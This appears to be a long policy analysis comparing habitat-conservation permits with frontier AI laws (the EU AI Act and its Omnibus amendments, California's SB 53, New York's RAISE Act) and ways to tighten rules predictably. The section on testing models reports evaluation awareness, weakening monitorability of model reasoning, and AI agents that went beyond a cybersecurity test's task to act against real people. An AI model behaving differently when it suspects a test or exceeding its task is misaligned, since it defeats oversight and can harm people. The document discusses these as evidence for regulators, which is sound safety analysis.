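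Two of Schrepel's criticisms of the AI Act go too far. Under Article 112, the Commission "shall, if necessary" propose revisions in response to new technology, whereas Schrepel says the article merely permits it to. The practical difference is small, because the Commission still judges whether revisions are necessary. Article 7 also lets the Commission remove high-risk uses from the list, not only add them as Schrepel claims, if a use no longer poses a significant risk and overall protection does not fall. The AI Act could not have abolished the Commission's monopoly on proposing legislation, because that monopoly comes from the EU treaties.

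The compute threshold partly supports Schrepel's diagnosis. Schrepel recommends leaving technical limits of this kind to faster secondary measures, which the Act already does. But the Commission did not change the threshold, even though it had the power to do so and was aware of the problem. More flexible powers would not have helped much without something to make the Commission use them.

The fourteen criteria also measure how well a law can change, and only a few of them, such as a fixed review date, help companies plan. A law could meet most of the fourteen and still leave developers unable to estimate next year's costs.

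### How the Omnibus delayed some duties and added others

EU institutions revised the Act ahead of its scheduled review. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025 and the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, just over eight months later. An American agency took almost seventeen months to rescind the definition of "harm". Ordinary legislation can be faster than agency action, at least when the change eases requirements and a deadline is approaching.

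The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. It also gave AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, another year, until 2 August 2028. It did not compensate companies that had spent two years preparing for August 2026. Parliament voted for the final text on 16 June, but it appeared in the Official Journal only on 24 July, nine days before the original date (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

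The official reason for the delay was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The reliability of the new dates therefore depends on that work. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes were largely cosmetic and mainly gave Brussels more time. If the standards are late again, companies will have reason to expect another postponement, and those that prepare early will again be taking a risk.

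The same regulation also tightened the Act by prohibiting AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it designed the system for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, a little over four months after publication. The stated reason was the spread of "nudification" apps since the Act's adoption, so this was a fairly quick revision in response to new evidence.

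Frontier developers got no delay for their models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms, because the Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models in place. In July 2025 more than forty European executives, including the heads of Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause covering both these models and high-risk systems.

An earlier revision shows that a broad definition can fail too. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. This approach no longer worked well after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because one model could write poems, give medical advice and produce software. Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models while the bill was under negotiation. If the Act had already been law, the same change would have needed an amending regulation.

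### Who keeps the benefit of the old rules?

The Act treats existing products in three ways, and the differences are large.

A general-purpose model that was on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Shavell thought Congress should have put a similar time limit on its exemption for old power plants. The delay probably matters little at the frontier, where developers replace their main models well within two years.

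For high-risk systems, the exemption can last indefinitely. If a company lawfully sells even one unit before the new rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a compliance deadline, which is August 2030.

The exemption depends on when the rules start to apply, so the Omnibus widened it by postponing that date. Suppose a company first sells a tool for screening job applicants in October 2027. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from its first day. Now it is exempt until someone redesigns it significantly. This gives the company a reason to avoid improvements that would end the exemption, including ones that would make the tool fairer or safer.

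Existing systems get no exemption from the prohibitions. A company whose image generator was lawful in November 2026 may have had to change or withdraw it in December. EU lawmakers protected existing systems longest where they expected moderate harm and not at all where they considered the practice intolerable, roughly as Shavell's analysis implies they should. It is less clear how a newly discovered danger in a frontier model would be treated.

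### California: the developer writes the detailed rules

California's SB 53 leaves most of the detail to the companies. It was signed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

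A company can revise its framework at any time without the state's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law sets no minimum standard for the justification. The framework must also explain how the company will update it, including any criteria that trigger an update, but the company chooses those criteria.

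This gives a developer unusual certainty, since it wrote most of its obligations under the statute and can rewrite them. In the invented case, the developer could replace its weak biological weapons test the day after the research appeared. It could also keep the test, or drop a stricter one because it had become expensive. If it deleted a requirement for two weeks of outside testing on 1 March, it would have until 31 March to disclose the change, and might release a model before then.

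Developers have both tightened and loosened their frameworks. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, shortly before applying a stricter security standard to a new model, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

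The largest change came after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to hold back more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. It replaced that commitment with published goals and regular risk reports, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. Under SB 53, the state can demand only that a developer publish its reason for such a change, whether or not the reason is persuasive.

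A company can also lose certainty by writing its own rule badly. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards applied only when such capability was combined with long-range autonomy, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A developer that wrote its framework alone has no agreed interpretation to cite, whereas a landowner in a dispute over a habitat plan could at least point to what the Services had agreed to.

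The legislature can tighten the statute itself with an ordinary bill, which normally takes effect on the 1 January after it passes. A developer might therefore get only about three months' notice. A bill passed as urgent, with a two-thirds majority, can take effect immediately.

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider scientific developments, federal and international thresholds, and comments from industry, academics and the open-source community. It must also favour definitions that let a company find out early, if possible before training a model, whether the law will apply to it. SB 53 is a rare frontier AI law in making regulatory certainty an explicit criterion for its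 own revision.

The department can only recommend changes. Changing a definition takes a new law, and the legislature has no duty to vote on the recommendations. The recommendations also don't have to address the content of the frameworks, where a weak test would appear. If evidence showed that every developer was using the same inadequate test, no California agency could order them to replace it.

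### New York: an agency with power to make rules

New York has given its financial regulator that kind of power, at least on paper. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the Department of Financial Services' authority to make and enforce rules under it as broad. The department would normally publish a proposal and take comments for at least 60 days. It could then add requirements without new legislation, although a court could strike down a rule that went beyond the statute. A new office in the department will administer the law and report every year.

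New York's frontier AI law has already changed a great deal. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that her signature was conditional on amendments, which the legislature then passed and she signed on 27 March 2026, 98 days after signing the original law.

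Most of the amendments to New York's RAISE Act made it narrower and closer to California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the June version covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in computing. The amended law identifies large developers by revenue instead of computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

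A revenue test gives companies certainty, because a company knows in January what it earned last year, long before it knows how much computing its next model will need. But revenue is a weak indicator of danger. A start-up with a very capable model and few customers escapes the additional duties. SB 1047 had a similar gap because it exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, which would have included DeepSeek's.

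Hochul wanted a more specific law, and the published text is more specific about which developers it covers. It is less specific about their duties in 2028, which depend partly on rules the department has yet to make. New York's regulator could respond to new evidence within months, but developers have no assurance about how much that response will cost them.

### What a state cannot promise

Even if California or New York promised to leave its law unchanged for ten years, a valid federal statute could still override it where the two conflict, which lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to curb state laws by executive order. The order, issued on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, directs federal agencies to challenge state laws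 that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To override one, the federal government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to pass a new statute. Until then, a developer must comply with the state law and plan for the possibility that it may be overridden. When ARI surveyed the field in August 2026, a federal frontier AI law existed only in company blueprints.

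The two states have taken a small step to reduce the conflict. Both let a state office accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's own, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes for New York. A developer could then send one kind of report, but only if a suitable federal standard exists. The arrangement does not cover the safety frameworks.

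Federal pre-emption could tighten the rules by replacing disclosure duties with compulsory tests, or loosen them by barring the states from acting without setting any federal rules. If it loosened them, the companies that had spent the most on complying with state law would lose the most. Their position would be much like that of investors in habitat credits after the Services rescinded the definition of "harm".

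### What developers and safety advocates ask for

Developers mean different things when they ask for certainty. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom in favour of harmonised rules, proposing that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU code or agreed to safety testing with a federal agency. OpenAI was concerned about having to satisfy several regulators at once, and its proposal would have left each of them free to tighten its own requirements. But a change to the EU code would then also change what a developer had to do in California.

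Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following month. It preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one, and it wrote that rules should evolve with the technology and that regulators should be able to update them. It also argued, among other things, that without a statute, competition might push companies to cut back their voluntary safety programmes. Anthropic revised its own programme five months later. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and for an antitrust waiver that would let rival developers coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, remarked that Europe had already put much of this into law.

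These statements come from interested parties. A large developer with an established compliance team can adapt to a changing rule more cheaply than a newcomer, so it gives up relatively little by supporting flexible rules. Many of the European executives who wanted a pause came from companies that use other firms' models, and those companies had less to gain from rules that kept changing.

Safety advocates worry more about a rule that stays too weak, or that becomes weaker without anyone noticing. Winter and Bullock want an agency to be able to update definitions. New York's rulemaking power may partly allow this, but California's recommendations do not. The Midas Project keeps a public record of changes to companies' safety policies, and in its complaint against OpenAI it treated a published framework as a promise the public could hold the company to. The group was also asking for certainty,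 on behalf of the people the framework is supposed to protect.

Current laws mainly give developers certainty about the procedure for changing the rules, and some also give them time to adjust. None limits how much a later change may cost them.

| Rule | Who can change it | Procedure | Evidence or timetable | Protection for those who complied before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Delegated act, three to six months after notification | When needed to reflect the state of the art; no date | Provider can contest its classification |
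| Rest of the EU AI Act | Parliament and Council, on the Commission's proposal | Mostly ordinary legislation | Bans and high-risk list every year; whole Act by August 2029 | Models from before August 2025 have until August 2027; no exemption from bans |
| EU code of practice | AI Office and participants | Revision, then the Commission's assessment | No date in the Act | Signatories can rely on it, without a presumption of conformity |
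| SB 53 | California legislature and governor | Ordinary bill | State recommendations on definitions every year from 2027 | Only the general limits on retroactive laws |
| Framework under SB 53 | The developer | Publication with reasons within 30 days | Review at least once a year | The developer decides |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York legislature and governor; Department of Financial Services | Bill, or agency rule after public comment | Annual reports by the new office | Only the general limits on retroactive laws |

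## Where does the comparison between habitat plans and AI fail?

Whether AI laws should copy the cost ceiling in habitat permits depends on how similar frontier models are to forests. The comparison is an inference from separate work on wildlife permits and on AI, and it fails in several ways.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* lists four features of emerging technologies that are useful for checking the comparison. Two of them, scarce early information and continual change, fit habitat plans fairly well, although forests change slowly. The other two, the possibility of extreme outcomes and people's reactions to regulation, take a different form in AI. For extreme outcomes, the paper recommends that regulators first specify what they fear and then work through scenarios to imagine the event before it happens. Where companies may get around a rule or turn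 against it, the paper advises regulators to prepare to cope with the harm as well as try to prevent it.

### What the government has to offer

The Services could bargain with landowners because harming endangered animals without a permit was illegal. Most AI rules instead add duties to an activity that is already lawful. A developer doesn't need California's permission to release a model, so the state can't withhold a permit to get concessions in return for stable rules.

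Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that the United States registers pesticides and medical devices but not AI models, while China registers algorithms and chatbots. In 2023 Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government in confidence about a model's size, training data, tests and known risks, but would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model was registered, so the government could halt a model's use by suspending its registration. The government could then grant and withdraw permission, somewhat as it does with a permit.

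The legal starting point is also changing in both fields. The European Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market, and the US government has been blocking releases on criteria it has not specified. A developer facing these powers would concede a lot for a clear promise. The Services, by contrast, have less to offer than before, because they now interpret the law as not requiring a permit for habitat damage alone. If a developer can lawfully go ahead without a deal, regulators have less reason to give it extra certainty, unless it provides something the law does not require, such as access for outside testers.

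### Decades and months

Large habitat permits typically last 30 to 50 years, far longer than the time between frontier AI models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, is dated 1 September. By 23 September, METR (2026) had evaluated a version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that environmental regulation is often "stuck in catch-up mode" even at its own pace.

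Landowners wanted promises that lasted 30 years because their projects took that long. An AI developer has to make its money from a model much sooner, so it can manage with a shorter promise. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that new evidence will call for a tighter rule. The chance that this happens at least once is 99.9% (1 − 0.8³⁰) during a 30-year freeze and about 28% during an 18-month freeze. The regulator can also apply its current rules to each new model, as it can when a permit is renewed, but it waits months instead of decades to do so.

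Data centres last longer than models, but a better safety test does not make a data centre useless, since the developer can train its next model there under the new rule. A limit on total computing could leave the building underused, so a developer might reasonably ask for several years' assurance against one. For tests and safeguards, the pace of AI favours frequent revision, with a short period of certainty for each model.

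The pace also affects where a regulator must set a trigger. In the earlier wildlife example, the trigger had to be 1.7 times the minimum population because the response would be delayed. Suppose a dangerous capability doubles every six months and a new rule takes 17 months, about as long as the repeal of the definition of "harm". The capability then grows by a factor of 2^(17/6), or about seven, before the rule takes effect. The trigger would have to be one-seventh of the dangerous level, and many harmless models would cross it. If the regulator could act in three months, the trigger could be about 70% of the dangerous level. A faster procedure for changing the rules would spare developers some false alarms.

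### How large the worst harm is

The harm from a failed habitat plan is mostly confined to the species and the places where it lives, though it can contribute to an extinction, which is as permanent as any harm from AI. The Services also may not issue a permit that is likely to jeopardize a species. The frontier AI laws address events that could kill large numbers of people. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt 2024) argues that policymakers have a responsibility to consider such risks as well as present ones, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of the harm that can result from overlooking them. In its September system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

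In the earlier worked example, there was a 20% chance of a harm of 500, the developer could prevent it for 100, and the power to tighten the rule was worth 80. Suppose instead that the harm is 500 in 99 cases out of 100 and 100,000 in the remaining case. The average harm is then 0.99 × 500 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,495, and the power to tighten is worth 0.2 × (1,495 − 100) = 279. About two-thirds of the average harm comes from the one case in a hundred.

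A freeze would now cost the public an expected 299 instead of 100. Reimbursing the developer would still cost an expected 20, because the developer's compliance cost has not changed. So the possibility of an extreme outcome is a strong reason not to promise that a rule will stay the same, but it is no reason to refuse to reimburse developers when the rule changes.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recognises that extreme benefits are possible too. If a tighter rule delayed a model that would have helped find an important medicine, the loss could far exceed the developer's 100. A regulator that considered only the worst harm would therefore tighten rules too readily.

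The power to revise a rule also does not help if the first evidence of a danger is the disaster itself. Holling and colleagues accepted trial and error only where the experimenter could survive the error. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats from the company's models separately, and the distinction matters for regulators too. They can start with a moderate rule against a reversible harm and correct it later, but the first version of a rule against an irreversible harm has to be strict enough, which means burdening developers before the evidence is complete.

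### Who can act after a release?

When a habitat plan fell short, the Services could act without the landowner if they had the money, for example by buying land. The options for dealing with a dangerous AI model depend on how the developer released it.

If an AI model runs only on computers the developer controls, the developer can add filters, limit access or withdraw the model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use with extra safeguards, and gave only vetted customers direct access to Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. It could later give more or fewer customers access to Mythos 5.1. Such changes are far easier than replacing an old forest, which may take centuries. But the government can't make them by itself, so it needs the power to order the developer to make them, even if it also pays for them.

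Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then keep a copy, and neither the developer nor the government can recall them all. Suspending the model's registration under Hadfield's scheme would stop law-abiding businesses from using it, but not a criminal who had already downloaded it.

The government could still protect people in other ways, such as by repairing vulnerable software or stockpiling vaccines. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends such "coping". It is a weaker remedy than buying 10,000 acres for a bird, because the defence may take years to build and nobody can estimate its price before knowing the danger. If the government took on the main responsibility for unforeseen needs, as it did under No Surprises, the public could face a bill with no upper limit.

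This favours keeping the power to tighten the rules after release if a model runs on the developer's own computers. If its weights will be published, the regulator has to tighten the rules beforehand. New duties would achieve little once a developer can no longer control a model, but promising not to impose them would let developers escape later regulation by making their models impossible to correct.

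### A few very large companies

The Services had hundreds of habitat plans to supervise, while only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks. A small team of officials could read them all closely. The staff shortage that left so many habitat plans unmonitored is therefore a weaker excuse for AI regulators, and continual revision is more practical.

However, each developer matters more than a typical landowner. The Services may lose one site if a landowner refuses a deal, but a regulator may lose much of what it could learn about the most capable models if a leading developer refuses to share its evidence. The developer can therefore demand more in return.

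Large AI developers also help write the general rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) discusses a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had drafted, and says the bill would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to critics that the company had "played a key role" in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. A company may want stricter duties in one law and limits on the regulator in another. Large landowners lobbied too, but no single timber company had this much influence over the Endangered Species Act. When so few companies benefit from an assurance, the public has more reason to insist on an open procedure for granting or changing it.

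The developers' size affects who should pay. Critics had pointed to compute deals worth $500 billion, which Amodei described as ordinary business. A company that can make such deals can pay for a new safety test much more easily than a family can give up part of its land, so the case for reimbursing the company is weak. But if a new rule made a large share of the computing useless, a government that had promised full reimbursement could owe billions of dollars. Any reimbursement promise would need to specify which costs it covered.

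Landowners and AI developers both react to rules, but developers can do so repeatedly. Some landowners cleared habitat before a protected animal could arrive. A developer can keep each new model just below a computing threshold, or train it to pass a named test without making it safer. A detailed rule that stays fixed for years would give developers time to find such gaps, which is a reason to make rules revisable. These reactions also make it risky to publish a test's exact content in advance, although doing so would help developers plan.

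### Counting birds and testing models

A murrelet flies inland the same way whether or not radar is counting it, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as people intend.

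A model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses evidence that the suspicion sometimes does affect behaviour. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during its safety audits, it found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this influence a choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better or the worse.

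The effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test. In 1,000 tests, it suspects 900 and misbehaves in one of the other 100. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, it will misbehave in 1% of cases there, ten times the measured rate of 0.1%. A regulator that acts only when the measured rate reaches 0.5% would see no reason to act.

Most habitat plans had poor monitoring because nobody paid for enough of it. Money alone may not solve the problem for AI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) conclude that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Monitoring models in use is becoming harder too. Developers commonly have one model check another's actions and written reasoning so they can stop it before it does harm. In *Evidence & Trends in AI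 Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make this possible and found many weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

Tests can also cause harm. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their task during a cybersecurity test and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October, after it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A trigger that depends on such a test can't work during a pause, so a rule would need to specify whether developers may release new models while testing is paused.

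Developers also control most of the evidence. Researchers can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but as Hadfield notes, academic scientists cannot reproduce the largest models and experiment on them. Landowners also had some control over access, but the murrelet researchers could compare the company's land with nearby public forests. An outside evaluator has no such alternative when a developer keeps its strongest model private.

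METR's recent reviews of Anthropic illustrate the problem. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it did not remove anything.

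METR later received much more information for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, and perhaps even a safety concern, but the redactions leave other researchers unable to check METR's conclusions.

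A thermometer can settle whether a stream has warmed by 1.0°C, but deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold for AI research ability takes much more judgement. METR and Anthropic did not fully agree about one such threshold, even though METR had extensive access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer therefore can't be sure when a regulator will decide that a model has crossed a threshold of this kind.

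When a regulator can't fully trust the tests done before release, it has more reason to keep the power to tighten the rules afterwards. Developers then have more reason to fear that it will use that power because of a misleading test, and to ask for an agreed way of resolving disputed results. The No Surprises rule dealt with disputes by making the Services prove that unforeseen circumstances existed. If an AI regulator had to meet the same burden, developers would have a reason to withhold the evidence it needed.

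## How could AI rules be tightened along a path developers can foresee?

A developer can plan for a stricter rule if it knows in advance what evidence would trigger it, who would decide, how long it would have to comply and how much it might have to spend. No single legal device settles all four questions, so lawmakers who want rules to be both predictable and revisable have to combine several.

| Device | What a developer can foresee | What remains open |
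|---|---|---|
| Fixed goals with revisable technical annexes | The purpose of the rule, and which parts can change quickly | The content of the next annex |
| Scheduled reviews | When a change is likely | Whether it comes, and what it requires |
| Triggers with pre-agreed responses | The event, the duty that follows and its rough cost | When the event will happen |
| Time-limited assurances | How long the present terms last | The terms after that |
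| Transition periods | How long it will have to comply | The change itself |
| Cost caps | The most it will have to spend | What it will have to do |
| Public compensation | Who will pay | Whether the money will be there |
| Sunset clauses | The date on which a rule or exemption lapses unless lawmakers renew it | Whether they will renew it |
| Emergency powers | The conditions that suspend the other promises | How officials will interpret those conditions |

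Some of these devices are less predictable than they look. The EU gave companies whose generative AI systems were already on the market extra time to mark their output as AI-generated. The Commission and the Council wanted six months, Parliament wanted three, and the final law allows four. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes this as a last-minute agreement. Companies could expect a transition period, but they could not know its length until the negotiators finished. A standing rule that new duties take effect after 90 days, unless lives are at risk, would have made the length easier to predict.

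The effect of a sunset clause depends on what expires. The International Center for Law & Economics, which argues for regulatory restraint, wants future AI rules to include sunset provisions and mandatory periodic review. These would protect companies from obsolete duties, but a useful safety rule would also lapse if the legislature was deadlocked on its expiry date. If an assurance expired during a deadlock, the ordinary rule would simply apply again. It is therefore safer to give assurances an automatic end date and to let safety duties lapse only after a review finds them unnecessary.

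### Which parts can change, and what starts a change

Schrepel, whose survey found EU digital laws better at detecting problems than at responding to them, offers four principles for combining such devices.

One option is a modular structure. Each law would identify its essential parts, such as core definitions and fundamental rights, which only the legislature could change. Technical standards and procedures could be revised faster. A developer would then know that the goal would stay the same even if the test protocol changed.

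Hadfield takes this separation further in a proposal developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set only the outcome, for instance that a model must not make it easier for a non-state group to develop a biological weapon than it already is with other tools. Competing private regulators, licensed by the government, would turn that outcome into tests and procedures, and each developer could compare the regulators' terms before choosing one. The regulators could revise their requirements quickly but would have to keep showing the government that their methods achieved the outcome. However, a regulator paid by the developers it oversees has a reason to be lenient, and the government might struggle to notice because, as Hadfield stresses, there is no established science for measuring these risks.

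Schrepel's principle of distributed sensing would require regulators to collect data on how a rule works, in machine-readable formats and in real time where feasible. Schrepel admits that such monitoring cannot record the companies nobody founded or the products nobody built because of a rule. Surveys of entrepreneurs, comparisons between countries and temporary exemptions provide only partial evidence of them. A regulator that sees every accident but no missing products may therefore tend to tighten its rules and never loosen them. Schrepel rightly replies that an adaptive law can move in both directions, while repealing a fixed law takes as much legislative effort as passing it. But regulators may not use their power to loosen a rule unless the law also specifies what evidence would start a loosening.

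Several kinds of trigger would start changes to the rules. Some would be measured indicators, such as a certain number of harmful incidents, that require the regulator to begin a review. Others would be dates, perhaps every year for technical annexes, every three years for operating rules and every five for the core of the law. At each date the regulator would have to propose a change or justify leaving the rule alone. Emergency triggers would cover events that cannot wait.

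More than one body would be able to start a review. Schrepel suggests that member states with at least 35% of the EU's population could demand one. France and Germany, which wanted the Commission to raise its computing threshold, together have about 34%, so they would have needed one small member state to join them.

The last principle is institutional memory. An expert body for each law would keep a public log of every change, recording the event that prompted it, the evidence and the reasons. A board would coordinate the laws. Developers could use the log to predict how the regulator will interpret a trigger, much as lawyers use past cases. The Services had nothing comparable for their hundreds of habitat plans.

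Schrepel argues that rules built this way satisfy the EU principle of legal certainty. The Court of Justice requires that people be able "to know precisely the extent of the obligations imposed on them". In Schrepel's view, a law can change and still meet this test, provided that the conditions and procedure for changing it are predictable. This is persuasive as a legal argument, since EU law does not generally entitle a business to an unchanged policy. It is less reassuring to an investor, because a developer may know that a review will follow the tenth serious incident and still have no idea whether the result will cost it $1 million or $100 million.

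### Laws that wait for a condition

A legislature can narrow that uncertainty by deciding now how the rules will change later. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, proposes laws that take effect only when stated conditions occur. Some would branch like a decision tree, so that if AI harmed children's education, for example, restrictions on their access would take effect, and if it helped, schools would get more money for AI. Others would use a sliding scale, with safety duties that increase as models become more capable. Developers would know in advance which rules their actions would bring into force.

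Several developers have made "if-then" pledges to add safeguards when a model reaches a given capability. Skladany considers these insufficient because they do not bind every company, carry no penalties and let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. But the proposal for public triggers is still mostly an outline. Lawmakers would have to agree on what counts as harm to education and how much of it AI had caused, which could be as hard as agreeing on the restrictions.

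In Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, who generally disagree about how much AI regulation is desirable, offer a more exact version. They suggest that a safety law should take effect once AI can cheaply automate compliance with it. Supporters of regulation would agree to wait, and opponents would commit to accepting the law later. Under their model clause, a ban on exporting neural networks with dangerous capabilities would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool could identify the banned networks. The tool would have to cost no more than $10,000 per check, with at most 1% false positives and 1% false negatives.

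Even with those error rates, many alarms will be false if few networks are dangerous. Suppose companies check 1,000 networks, of which 10 are dangerous. The tool flags about 10 dangerous networks and about 10 of the 990 harmless ones, so half of its alarms are false. The clause partly allows for this by requiring a readable summary that a person can check.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge two larger problems: a danger may appear before the tool does, and the clause does not require the Secretary to make the finding, so an administration that opposes the law could delay it indefinitely. A better clause would let outsiders submit evidence that the condition had been met, give the official 60 days to accept or reject it with reasons, and put the law into effect on a fixed later date regardless.

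In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a law of this kind, under which the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses would have started after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were available. Companies would then have had six months to comply, or twelve for AI in regulated products, with final dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. If the Commission had confirmed the standards on 1 March 2027, a company selling hiring software would have had to comply by September, three months before the final date.

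Parliament and the Council rejected the condition and kept only the final dates. According to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026), a Parliament spokesperson said they hoped this would increase clarity and predictability. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the Commission is also to have its supporting measures ready in time, to avoid further delays.

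The condition was hard for companies to predict because it depended on a Commission decision. A score on a published test would have been easier to follow. But the fixed dates removed only the risk of an early start, and companies still depend on standards that may be late again.

### Limits on cost in existing law

A federal rule limits the power of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to impose new requirements, called backfits, on plants it has already licensed. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the NRC must normally produce a documented analysis showing that a backfit would substantially increase protection and that this increase justifies the costs, which the plant's owner still pays.

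The rule has exceptions for changes that bring a plant into compliance or secure "adequate protection" of the public. NRC guidance still requires a documented evaluation that explains why the exception applies. A court has held that the NRC may not consider economic costs when it determines what adequate protection requires, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*.

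Utah already gives short assurances to individual AI companies. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to adjust how an existing rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period, but the agency regulating the industry must also consent, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under a section of the Utah Code (2026) enacted in 2024, an agreement lasts up to 12 months and can be extended once for another 12.

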